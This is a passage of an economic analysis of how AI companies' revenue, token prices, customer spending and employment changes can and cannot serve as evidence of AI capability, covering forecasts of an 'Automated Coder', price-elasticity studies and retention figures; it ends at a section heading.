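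Epoch AI also found that supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold. After a year at those rates, buyers would want 2.9 times the available supply at the old price. If each 1% rise in price reduced purchases by about 1%, the price would have to rise 2.9-fold, and revenue would still grow tenfold. If each 1% rise reduced purchases by about 2%, the price would rise 1.7-fold and revenue 5.8-fold, so the shortage would hold down revenue as well as usage.

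A company can also ration its service without raising the price, and it then earns less than customers would willingly have spent. Anthropic, for example, has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

The shortage continued after Epoch AI's May estimate. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for chips still exceeded supply. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon raised one of its hourly prices for an H100 chip from $5.19 to $5.97, or 15%, between August and October.

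The leading labs could get more computing power by outbidding other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Existing contracts and the labs' finances limit how quickly they can buy the rest, but a lab whose models earned close to human wages could afford to pay a lot for it.

Limited computing power also changes which wage bill AI revenue should be compared with. Epoch AI considered a case in which OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers. If each replaced an employee who cost $100,000 a year, they would do $700 billion worth of work, or 3.5% of the $20 trillion wage bill. OpenAI could hardly earn more than that from them, even if each were as good as the employee it replaced. Comparing its revenue with the full $20 trillion would make the models look much weaker than they were.

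The number of AI agents that the available chips can run is rising quickly. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?* (2026), Epoch AI notes that the chips now being built could support more agents than the United States has workers. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

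The price of AI agents' work depends partly on how much work there is for them. An agent can run 8,760 hours a year, so 33 million agents could work as many hours as about 139 million full-time employees. If they were always busy, they would earn $1.4 trillion a year at $5 an hour, or $145 billion at $0.50. If buyers can't find enough suitable tasks, many agents will sit idle and sellers will cut prices towards the cost of running them. AI companies could then have far more capable agents than today without much more revenue.

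Low revenue is weak evidence of low capability when computing power is plentiful. Suppose a model can do the work of employees who cost $50 an hour, and checking its work costs $25 an hour. Buyers would save money at any price below $25 an hour, but with plenty of chips and several sellers, the price might be $1. At that price, annual revenue of $100 billion would pay for 100 billion hours of work, about as much as 48 million full-time employees do in a year.

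Suppose there are only enough chips to run 10 million agents for 2,000 hours a year each, and employers have many more than 10 million suitable jobs. Employers who knew how to use the agents would bid up to $25 an hour, and revenue would approach $500 billion. If revenue stayed at $100 billion without rationing, either few employers would have learned to use the agents or the agents couldn't do the work.

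Computing power was scarce in 2026, so low revenue that year is stronger evidence against human-level performance across knowledge work than the same revenue would be if chips were plentiful. This assumes that quotas and slow adoption were not holding back a great deal of demand.

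## Projecting capability from revenue growth

Some forecasters use the growth of AI revenue, rather than its level, to predict when AI systems will reach a given capability. They measure how fast revenue has risen as models improved, guess how much revenue would accompany a future milestone, and calculate when models will reach it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added such a method to its forecast of the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

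### From revenue to a date

The forecast needs an estimate of how capable a system must be to count as an Automated Coder. The group originally based this estimate on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The group now also uses revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies.

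For revenue, the forecasters fit the leading model developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the ECI, the combined benchmark score. They find that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, so

R = R0 × 10^((E − E0)/15),

where R0 and E0 are today's revenue and ECI score, and R is revenue at a score of E. Solving for the score at which revenue reaches a threshold R* gives

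E* = E0 + 15 × log10(R*/R0).

The forecasters put the current ECI at 161, rising 15 points a year. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July. If the threshold were $1 trillion, revenue would have to grow 15.4-fold, which corresponds to a rise of about 18 points in the ECI. The index would reach 179 after 1.2 years, in October 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would reach 179 only a month later.

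Because the formula ties revenue to the ECI rather than to the date, the forecast can change if companies build data centres more slowly or if AI systems start to speed up AI research. But the formula leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the profit margin on each answer and the share of computing power that serves customers. A company that raises that share from 30% to 60% can double its sales without a better model, but it can't double the share again.

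Partly for this reason, the forecasters don't assume that revenue will keep growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has for several years. They expect growth to slow soon and use five to seven times a year as the current rate. At sixfold growth, revenue reaches $1 trillion in 1.5 years instead of 1.2, which moves the date to February 2028. If the ECI still rises 15 points a year, this slower growth implies that a tenfold increase in revenue corresponds to a 19-point rise in the ECI.

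The fit also depends on whose revenue it uses. The table compares three series over a period when the best ECI score rose about 18 points, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 161.

| Revenue | Start of 2025 | July or August 2026 | Growth per year | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $65 billion | 14-fold | 10 |
| Whichever developer led | $5.5 billion (OpenAI) | $65 billion (Anthropic) | 4.8-fold | 17 |
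| Both companies | $6.5 billion | $105 billion | 5.6-fold | 15 |

The last column is rough because o1 was well ahead of the trend. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen 23 points over the period, and all three numbers would be about a quarter higher, but the differences between the rows would remain. Anthropic started small and overtook its main rival, so its growth exaggerates how much more customers pay for better models. The assumed growth of five to seven times a year is a slowdown for Anthropic, but the two companies together were already growing at about that rate.

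### The choice of threshold

The forecasters have to guess what the leading company's revenue would be when an Automated Coder first exists. The thresholds in the next table are illustrations, not the forecasters' estimates. All the dates are projected from revenue of $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

| Threshold | ECI points needed | Date at tenfold yearly growth | Date at sixfold | Date at twofold |
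|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 3 | October 2026 | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| $1 trillion | 18 | October 2027 | February 2028 | July 2030 |
| $10 trillion | 33 | October 2028 | May 2029 | November 2033 |

Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds 15 points. It delays the date when revenue reaches the threshold by a year if revenue grows tenfold annually, by 15 months if it grows sixfold, and by more than three years if it only doubles. By comparison, moving the growth rate from one end of the forecasters' range to the other changes the $1 trillion date by less than four months.

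A reply under the AI Futures Project's earlier update suggests setting the threshold at the point where AI coding revenue is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers, which is roughly $1 trillion a year worldwide. If customers spent that much on AI coding, and the leading AI company had half the market and got half its revenue from coding, its total revenue would be $1 trillion a year.

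That calculation assumes AI coding costs as much as human coding. If AI did all the same work for a tenth of the wage, the leading developer would earn only $100 billion. A lower price can therefore move the threshold from the second row of the table to the first without any change in the AI's ability. An AI company could also use an Automated Coder internally for months before selling it, and its revenue during those months would come from weaker models.

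Revenue can also reach a threshold without Automated Coder. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* describes a projection in which ChatGPT would directly provide only $50 billion of the company's 2028 revenue, equivalent to 210 million Plus subscriptions. Epoch AI thought OpenAI would probably also compete for advertising and shopping revenue that now goes to Google, Amazon and Meta. In the same discussion as their reply about thresholds, the forecasters said that advertising alone could bring OpenAI $100 billion a year, which would meet the lowest threshold in the table without any improvement in coding.

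### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift than to revenue or time horizons, mainly because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Uplift also seems to grow more nearly exponentially with capability than time horizons do. However, time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

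The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, estimates that current uplift is 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

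log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Using the full model's median uplift at the milestone, which is 32, would add less than four months to the forecast, whereas a tenfold error in the revenue threshold adds at least a year. This supports the forecasters' main reason for preferring uplift.

The weakness of uplift is that nobody knows its current value well. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between low measurements of developer productivity and an average of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff. If the true uplift were 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months, a year longer.

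A reader of the August post also questioned whether any speed-up can show that a company no longer needs its programmers. A tool might make programmers 20 times as productive and still produce nothing without them. In the notation used earlier for the milestone, Y(H, A) could be 20 times Y(H, 0) while Y(0, A) was zero. A reply under the post argued that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how close AI is to doing all of it. For example, if AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed, uplift is 20. An uplift of 20 would then mean that AI was doing almost all the work, though the company would still need programmers for the rest.

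### Do three methods agree independently?

The AI Futures Project was surprised and somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo says he was struck that they agreed "independently", since he guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give. This is better than adjusting each method until it gives the expected answer. The forecasters admit that they may still have been subconsciously biased, and that one of them, Eli Lifland, saw results from the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

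Even with no bias, the three methods all use the same model to predict when AI systems will be capable enough to count as an Automated Coder, though they set different thresholds for that. If progress slows because companies run short of chips, all three dates will be too early. The evidence also overlaps, because Anthropic is the leading developer in the revenue method and surveys of its staff are a large part of the evidence on uplift. Its coding agents raised both revenue and uplift at once.

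The methods also leave forecasters a lot of freedom. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a threshold between $100 billion and $10 trillion can produce any date from October 2026 to May 2029. A forecaster who already expected an Automated Coder in 2028 would find a threshold of about $1 trillion natural. The time-horizon method allows even more freedom. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's.

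Averaging the three methods' dates helps much less if their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose each date has a standard error of two years. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 1.2 years. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 1.9 years, so the second and third methods would add almost no precision.

Kokotajlo cites a fourth method as further agreement, comparing real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. He estimates that events have moved at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. But the same group chose the scenario's dates. Agreement would be more convincing if people with different views about AI timelines chose the revenue threshold and the uplift threshold separately, and published both before anyone calculated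 a date.

### Progress or diffusion

All these revenue projections assume that future improvements in AI will raise revenue as much as past ones seemed to. You and Bye ask how much of the growth came from progress in the models and how much from diffusion. Diffusion usually slows after a few years because most of the likely customers have already bought the product. Growth could continue longer if each new level of capability started its own wave of adoption.

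OpenAI's revenue after the launch of ChatGPT is a precedent for rapid growth that soon slowed. Its revenue was about $28 million in 2022, including the month after the launch. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised that to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, but revenue only tripled in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when they became good enough for many more customers to want them. If so, the rapid growth of 2026 could soon slow, unless AI reaches further thresholds such as completing large projects or automating white-collar work outside programming.

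Thresholds like these don't fit well with a smooth relationship between revenue and the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen linearly since September 2024, but the two companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first eight months of 2026. At 14 ECI points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to a gain of about 21 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. The same gain on the index raised revenue more when it made coding agents reliable enough to work unsupervised.

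The steady rise of the ECI also makes it hard to tell how much revenue growth came from better models and how much from diffusion. When capability increases by the same amount every year, any quantity that grows exponentially with time also grows exponentially with capability. If customers had adopted AI at a steady exponential rate for reasons unrelated to better models, revenue would have fitted the formula just as well.

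Suppose revenue grows tenfold while the ECI rises 15 points, but revenue would have tripled over the same period even if the models had stayed the same. Better models then account for only a 3.3-fold increase. Once diffusion was complete, a tenfold increase would require 29 points rather than 15. Growing from $65 billion to $1 trillion would require 34 points, which would take 2.3 years instead of 1.2.

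Diffusion matters even more for longer projections. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated frontier AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group found this somewhat silly because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but gave it some weight because AI could in principle do everything. In a later calculation by You and Bye, revenue triples every year and reaches the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation "very naive" and not really a reasonable forecast.

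The fitted formula, in which revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, gives an even faster result. Anthropic's revenue would match the world's 2025 output of $118 trillion after another 49 points, in late 2029. The relationship almost certainly has to weaken well before then. Reaching a $1 trillion threshold requires it to hold while revenue grows another 15-fold, about as much as the two companies' combined revenue has grown since the start of 2025. Reaching $10 trillion requires 154-fold growth, and would mean that one company earned half of the middle estimate of what the world pays knowledge workers. Forecasts for higher thresholds depend more on growth that no technology company has ever achieved.

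### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how much a single company's revenue can mislead. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz called the third-quarter result "not good growth", based on a leaked figure that implied 45%. The second quarter's rate compounds to 36-fold a year and the third's to 4.6-fold, which is slightly below the range that the AI Futures Project assumed in August.

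The formula would imply from these sales that the ECI rose 5.8 points in the second quarter and 2.5 in the third, but nothing about the models suggests that progress fell by more than half. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become weaker relative to their rivals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, while people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth.

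On this explanation, Anthropic's sales depend on how good its models are compared with OpenAI's, so its growth could slow while the best available models kept improving. Adding the two companies' revenue removes this problem, because the total stays the same when a customer moves from one to the other.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's growth | Combined growth | Anthropic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
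| First | | | 45% |
| Second | 144% | 75% | 63% |
| Third | 47% | 48% | 63% |

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI rose substantially in the second quarter and then held steady. On a log scale, where growth in share and growth in the total add up, the end of these share gains accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's slowdown. The other third came from slower growth in the combined revenue, which competition between the two companies can't explain.

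The combined figures are imperfect because OpenAI's part is estimated from leaks and the total omits Google and other AI sellers. Industry-wide estimates would be better, but they are infrequent. Price changes also affect any revenue series. Adding back the roughly $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts would raise its third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%.

An earlier forecast had the same difficulty with individual companies. Discussing its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that extending trends would put Anthropic's revenue at $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and OpenAI's at $60 billion. The forecasters found it hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI by so much with less computing power, and thought its growth might slow. By the end of July, Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was around $40 billion, so the trend had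 been a better guide to which company would lead than the forecasters' doubts. The trend was less accurate about OpenAI's revenue, which was still about $50 billion a year at the end of November.

The combined growth of 48% in the third quarter compounds to about 4.8-fold a year, close to 2025's 4.7-fold. This fits You and Bye's suggestion that coding agents caused a temporary burst of growth, but it doesn't yet show that the market is saturating. If growth fell to about 19% a quarter, revenue would only double each year. At 14 ECI points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would then accompany a 47-point rise in ECI. A forecast that used 15 points instead would predict the Automated Coder years too early, even if its threshold were right.

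## Reading spending on model usage

A customer's bill for an AI model can rise when the model hasn't improved and fall when it has. It is the product of three quantities:

spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks.

Suppose a law firm uses a model to review contracts. The table shows its first year and two ways the next year could go.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per review | Reviews | Spending |
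|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Same model, longer reasoning | $10 | 200,000 | 15,000 | $30,000 |
| Better model | $4 | 50,000 | 20,000 | $4,000 |

In the second row, the firm sends the same model 50% more contracts and lets it reason for longer, which doesn't help it catch more mistakes. Spending triples, but capability doesn't change. In the third row, a better model catches more mistakes with half the tokens. The firm doubles its reviews and still pays 60% less than in the first year.

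Sellers' price lists show only the first of the three quantities. Willison gives the example of two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which launched at the same price per token. Google says Argon uses fewer tokens per turn, so the same work should cost less on it.

The price per token is an average of very different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At low reasoning effort, 90% of the tokens were cached input (text the model had already processed), but they made up only 27% of the cost. The model's output was under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. A coding tool that rereads the same files more often can therefore use many more tokens without adding much to the cost.

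### How fast prices are falling

Using spending to estimate how much more work AI is doing requires correcting for price, and researchers disagree widely about how fast prices are falling. If spending grows fivefold in a year, customers are buying 65 times as much if prices fall 13-fold over that year, but only 8.5 times as much if they fall 1.7-fold. Both rates of price decline come from research published in 2026.

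The higher one is from David Roodman and Lynette Bye, who wrote for Epoch AI in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman report the same figure for the period since 2023. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token limits.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also measured the cost of whole tasks, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. The rate also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the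 cost of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in the price per token. Individual models' list prices fell by just 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. But sellers mostly improve their offer by releasing a better model at a similar price, which this measure misses. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and found that prices at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

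Part of the conflict is about whether to track the lowest price or an average. Suppose three equally capable models cost $10 per million tokens and a fourth is released at $1. The lowest price has fallen by 90%, but the geometric mean, the kind of average that suits Zhu's method, has fallen by only 44%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell fairly slowly. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell by 37% a year.

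Zhu's main index weights every model equally, regardless of how much it is used. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, prices at equal capability fell about sevenfold in a year, and about 22-fold when Zhu weighted the models by tokens used. The sample is small and may not represent the whole market, but it suggests that prices for widely used models fell much faster than 40%.

The studies also cover different periods. Zhu's index fell in a few steps in 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and then did not fall from January to July 2026. A study that ended in November 2025 would have included all the large drops but missed the flat months.

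Zhu's result for tokens does not contradict the 13-fold figure, which is for tasks. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the data couldn't show whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu couldn't tell from them whether models had come to use fewer tokens per task. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's estimate. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a result for tasks, which Zhu has withdrawn.

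Price comparisons at equal capability also depend on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. Zhu suspected that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models had leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it reduced the yearly price fall from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that takes the capability estimates at face value. This is possible because two capability scales can rank models in the same order but put different distances between them. The revenue formula in the previous section has the same weakness, since it relies on the distance between models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

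The best available estimate is that the lowest cost of getting a fixed piece of work done falls five- to 13-fold a year. That range doesn't apply to everyone's spending, because few customers keep buying the same level of performance from year to year.

Customers who always want the best model face rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models on benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming. Redwood Research likewise found that limiting cost made little difference to how fast models progressed to longer tasks. The length of task they could complete doubled around every three months, even under strict limits. However, models may succeed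 mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look more affordable than they are.

Sellers can also cut the price of an existing model overnight. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's price by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 20% on 30 July. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reports that better low-level code reduced the cost of serving the model by 20% and that other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would lower costs by about 30%, so most of Luna's price cut must have come from other savings or a smaller profit on each token. A customer whose use of Luna stayed the same would have paid a fifth as much for the same capability.

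### What buyers do when prices change

Whether a price cut raises or lowers spending depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If the price falls by a factor f and the elasticity has size e, then

new spending / old spending = f^(e − 1).

If the price falls tenfold, spending rises by 26% with an elasticity of 1.1 but falls by 37% with an elasticity of 0.8. So a small error in the estimated elasticity can change a forecast from growth to decline.

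Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model there, and the researchers measured how usage changed as those companies' prices moved from day to day. The elasticity was just above one. The researchers call this estimate preliminary because they couldn't completely rule out that demand was influencing prices.

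When one host raises its price, developers can move to another host of the identical model. If every host raised its price at once, developers would have fewer alternatives, so demand across the whole market is probably less elastic than demand for a single host. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts increase total spending in the short run.

A larger test came from a 50% discount on OpenAI's two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. The discount ran from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Three days after it began, OpenAI cut its own prices, which brought the total reduction to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at full price. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, by the marketplace OpenRouter, compares usage before and during the discount. (The Jevons paradox occurs when a saving leads people to consume more in total.)

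| Model | Price during the discount, as a share of launch price | Daily tokens, compared with before | Approximate spending, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | |

The last two columns are calculated from the others and ignore the smaller discount of the first three days. The discounts probably explain most of the increase. Usage of a new model tends to rise quickly even without a discount, and Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that adoption on OpenRouter levels off within weeks of a release. But all three models launched on 9 July, and Sol grew by only 11%.

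It is less clear whether the extra tokens were new demand. OpenRouter reports that about three-quarters of the share gained by Terra and Luna came from other companies' models. But shares must add up to 100%, so a model that grows faster than the rest takes share from them even if nobody stops using them. For example, if Terra and Luna grew from 1 billion to 8 billion tokens a day while all other models stayed at 99 billion, the others' share would fall from 99% to about 93%. Usage of non-OpenAI models rose slightly during the discount, although usage of Anthropic's models did not. Much of the extra use of Terra and Luna was therefore probably new, though rivals might have grown faster without the discounts.

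Short-run elasticities can mislead, as usage after the discount shows. When OpenRouter's discount ended on 14 August, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, though OpenAI's own cuts remained. With an elasticity above one, usage should have fallen by more than half, but over the next six days it was 38% higher than the discount-period average. Developers need time to test a model and move their work to it, so some of the response to the lower price came after the price had risen again. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models kept using them, so a minority of large accounts must have produced the growth.

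Spending on any one model is poor evidence about AI as a whole because the most popular models change so quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none of them existed ten months earlier. On Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, by contrast, more than half of firms used just one model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. The firms that used several models appear to try out alternatives occasionally rather than keep a separate model for each kind of task.

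### Paying more for a newer model

A buyer's choice between two models is better evidence of capability than the size of the buyer's bill. Suppose a translation agency can translate a document with last year's model for $1 or with a new one for $3. If it chooses the new one, it must think the improvement is worth at least $2 per document. Its total spending could be $300 or $3 million, depending on how many clients it has, how quickly its lawyers approved the purchase and how much it had budgeted. These factors matter little to its choice between the models because they affect both equally.

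The comparison must use the price per task. If the new model costs three times as much per token but uses a third as many tokens, the agency pays no premium for it, and its choice shows only that it thinks the new model is at least as good.

The OpenRouter discounts gave Sol's users this kind of choice, since they could move to Terra at 60% off or to Luna at 90% off. Some may have moved, but Sol's usage still grew slightly. Many of its users evidently thought the more capable model was worth much more than the cheaper ones, at least for the few weeks of the offer.

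The market as a whole shows a similar preference. By the end of 2025, the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen about a thousandfold, yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Customers were moving to better models as those became affordable. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the journal version of the research, which puts the token-weighted median benchmark score of the models in use at 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year. A customer who stayed at the January level of performance could have paid far less by December.

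Still, some upgrades provide little evidence about value. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and new Sonnet models on OpenRouter mainly took users from older ones. Those users preferred the new model but didn't have to pay more for it, so their choice doesn't show how much better it was.

A premium can also reflect things other than capability. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models received 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open-weight models, or about 96% of the spending. Yet open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Either the closed models have abilities that the benchmarks miss, or customers are paying for speed, data protection, a familiar name or the convenience of not switching. Having buyers test both models on their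 own work, without knowing which was which, could help separate these explanations.

Similarly, a new model may be better even if users pay no premium for it. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly choose models close to the frontier, but people who want translation or role-play use much weaker ones. A model that can prove theorems may be no more useful than its predecessor for translating a menu. Most tokens in these data go to models well below the best available, so average spending is weak evidence of what the best models can do.

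### What customer retention leaves out

Anthropic's prospectus includes a measure that comes closer to tracking repeated choices by the same buyers. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic's rate was about 900% in September 2026, so for every $100 the group had spent a year earlier, it was now spending about $900.

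This figure excludes new customers, so it doesn't measure how fast new firms are adopting Claude. If the rate covers all of Anthropic's customers and compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, existing customers supplied about $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, or 73%. Most of Anthropic's growth would then have come from existing customers spending more.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid according to how much they used, and many of them could have cut their bills by using less. Their spending is therefore fairly strong evidence that they found Claude useful. By contrast, a firm tied to a five-year licence would be counted as retained even if its staff had stopped using the program.

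But the average can hide large differences between customers, because those with the largest bills count most. The Indian Express also reports that two customers accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Suppose these two made up a quarter of the starting group's spending and their bills grew 20-fold. The other customers' combined spending would have needed to grow only 5.3-fold to bring the average to 900%, and many of the smallest could have left. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the median customer's growth and the share of customers who stopped buying.

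The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose roughly 12-fold, and more than 1,900 of them now spend at least $1 million. If each customer's spending grew ninefold, anyone who had been spending a little over $11,000 would now spend more than $100,000. Much of the rise could come from the same growth that produced the 900% figure, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

Retention also combines the three parts of the bill. Ninefold spending could mean nine times as many tasks at the same cost per task, or the same number of tasks at nine times the cost per task. The second is possible for a customer who always uses the newest model with long reasoning, since nine lies within the three- to 18-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues found for frontier models. That customer would have judged the better answers worth the extra money, which is evidence of improvement but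 not of wider use. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of completed tasks, if it could count them.

A firm that spent $10,000 on a trial for one team and then gave Claude to nine teams would show 900% retention even if the model had not changed. The expansion would be good evidence that the trial went well, but much of the growth would come from more teams using a capability that Claude already had when the trial began.

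### Whether the spending buys output

Customers may misjudge what they get for their money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* tested an agent on five programming problems, using eleven sets of instructions and several levels of reasoning effort. On four of the problems, the agent succeeded almost every time under nearly all conditions, so paying for more reasoning could usually improve little. The exception was on one of those four, which the agent solved 47% of the time when it received only the original fault report and used low effort. High effort raised that to 99%, but so did clearer instructions, with an average of 99.6% across the ten structured versions. A customer who buys more reasoning to make up for vague instructions is therefore paying for an improvement that clearer instructions could have provided.

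People can also misjudge whether AI saves them time. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. These developers might well have paid for a tool that was slowing them down.

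The result applied to AI tools from early 2025 and to people who already knew their code thoroughly, so even then it wasn't a good estimate for programmers in general. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

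That refusal is a sign of how much the developers valued the tools, but it is less convincing because the first trial showed that developers could be confident about a saving that didn't exist. Their later confidence may be justified, but only measurements of finished work could show that.

The link between spending and usefulness is even weaker when the person using the AI doesn't decide whether to pay for it. Suppose a company ranks its 100 programmers by the number of tokens they use. The programmers start running agents on unnecessary work, and the average monthly bill per programmer rises from $500 to $1,500. The company now pays an extra $1.2 million a year to produce the same software. The AI company would record higher revenue and excellent retention until the customer compared its bill with the software its programmers had produced.

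## Reading changes in jobs and pay

The same improvement in AI can raise or lower employment, and pay need not move in the same direction as jobs. This makes employment harder to interpret as evidence of AI capability than it first appears. It looks like better evidence than spending because firms should need fewer people if AI can do their work, whatever they pay for the AI.

### Hours worked and the price of output

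Suppose AI raises what an accountant produces in an hour by 25%. If hourly pay stays the same and competition passes the whole saving on to clients, the price of accounting falls by 20%, because 1/1.25 = 0.8. The effect on employment then depends on how much more accounting clients buy. If output per hour rises by a factor g and the price elasticity has size e, clients buy g^e times as much, and

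new hours / old hours = g^(e − 1).

| Price elasticity | Price | Quantity sold | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20% | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | −20% | +25% | no change |
| 2 | −20% | +56% | +25% |

The AI is equally capable in all three rows. Tax returns probably belong near the first row, since a household files one a year however little it costs. Custom software may be closer to the third, because many firms would buy more of it if it cost less. Buyers also need time to find new uses for a cheaper product, so hours worked may fall at first and recover later.

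If firms leave their prices unchanged and take the saving as profit, sales don't change and hours fall by 20%, however elastic demand is. The example also assumes that people can easily join or leave the occupation. Where training takes years, extra demand raises pay before it raises employment.

### When people become the bottleneck

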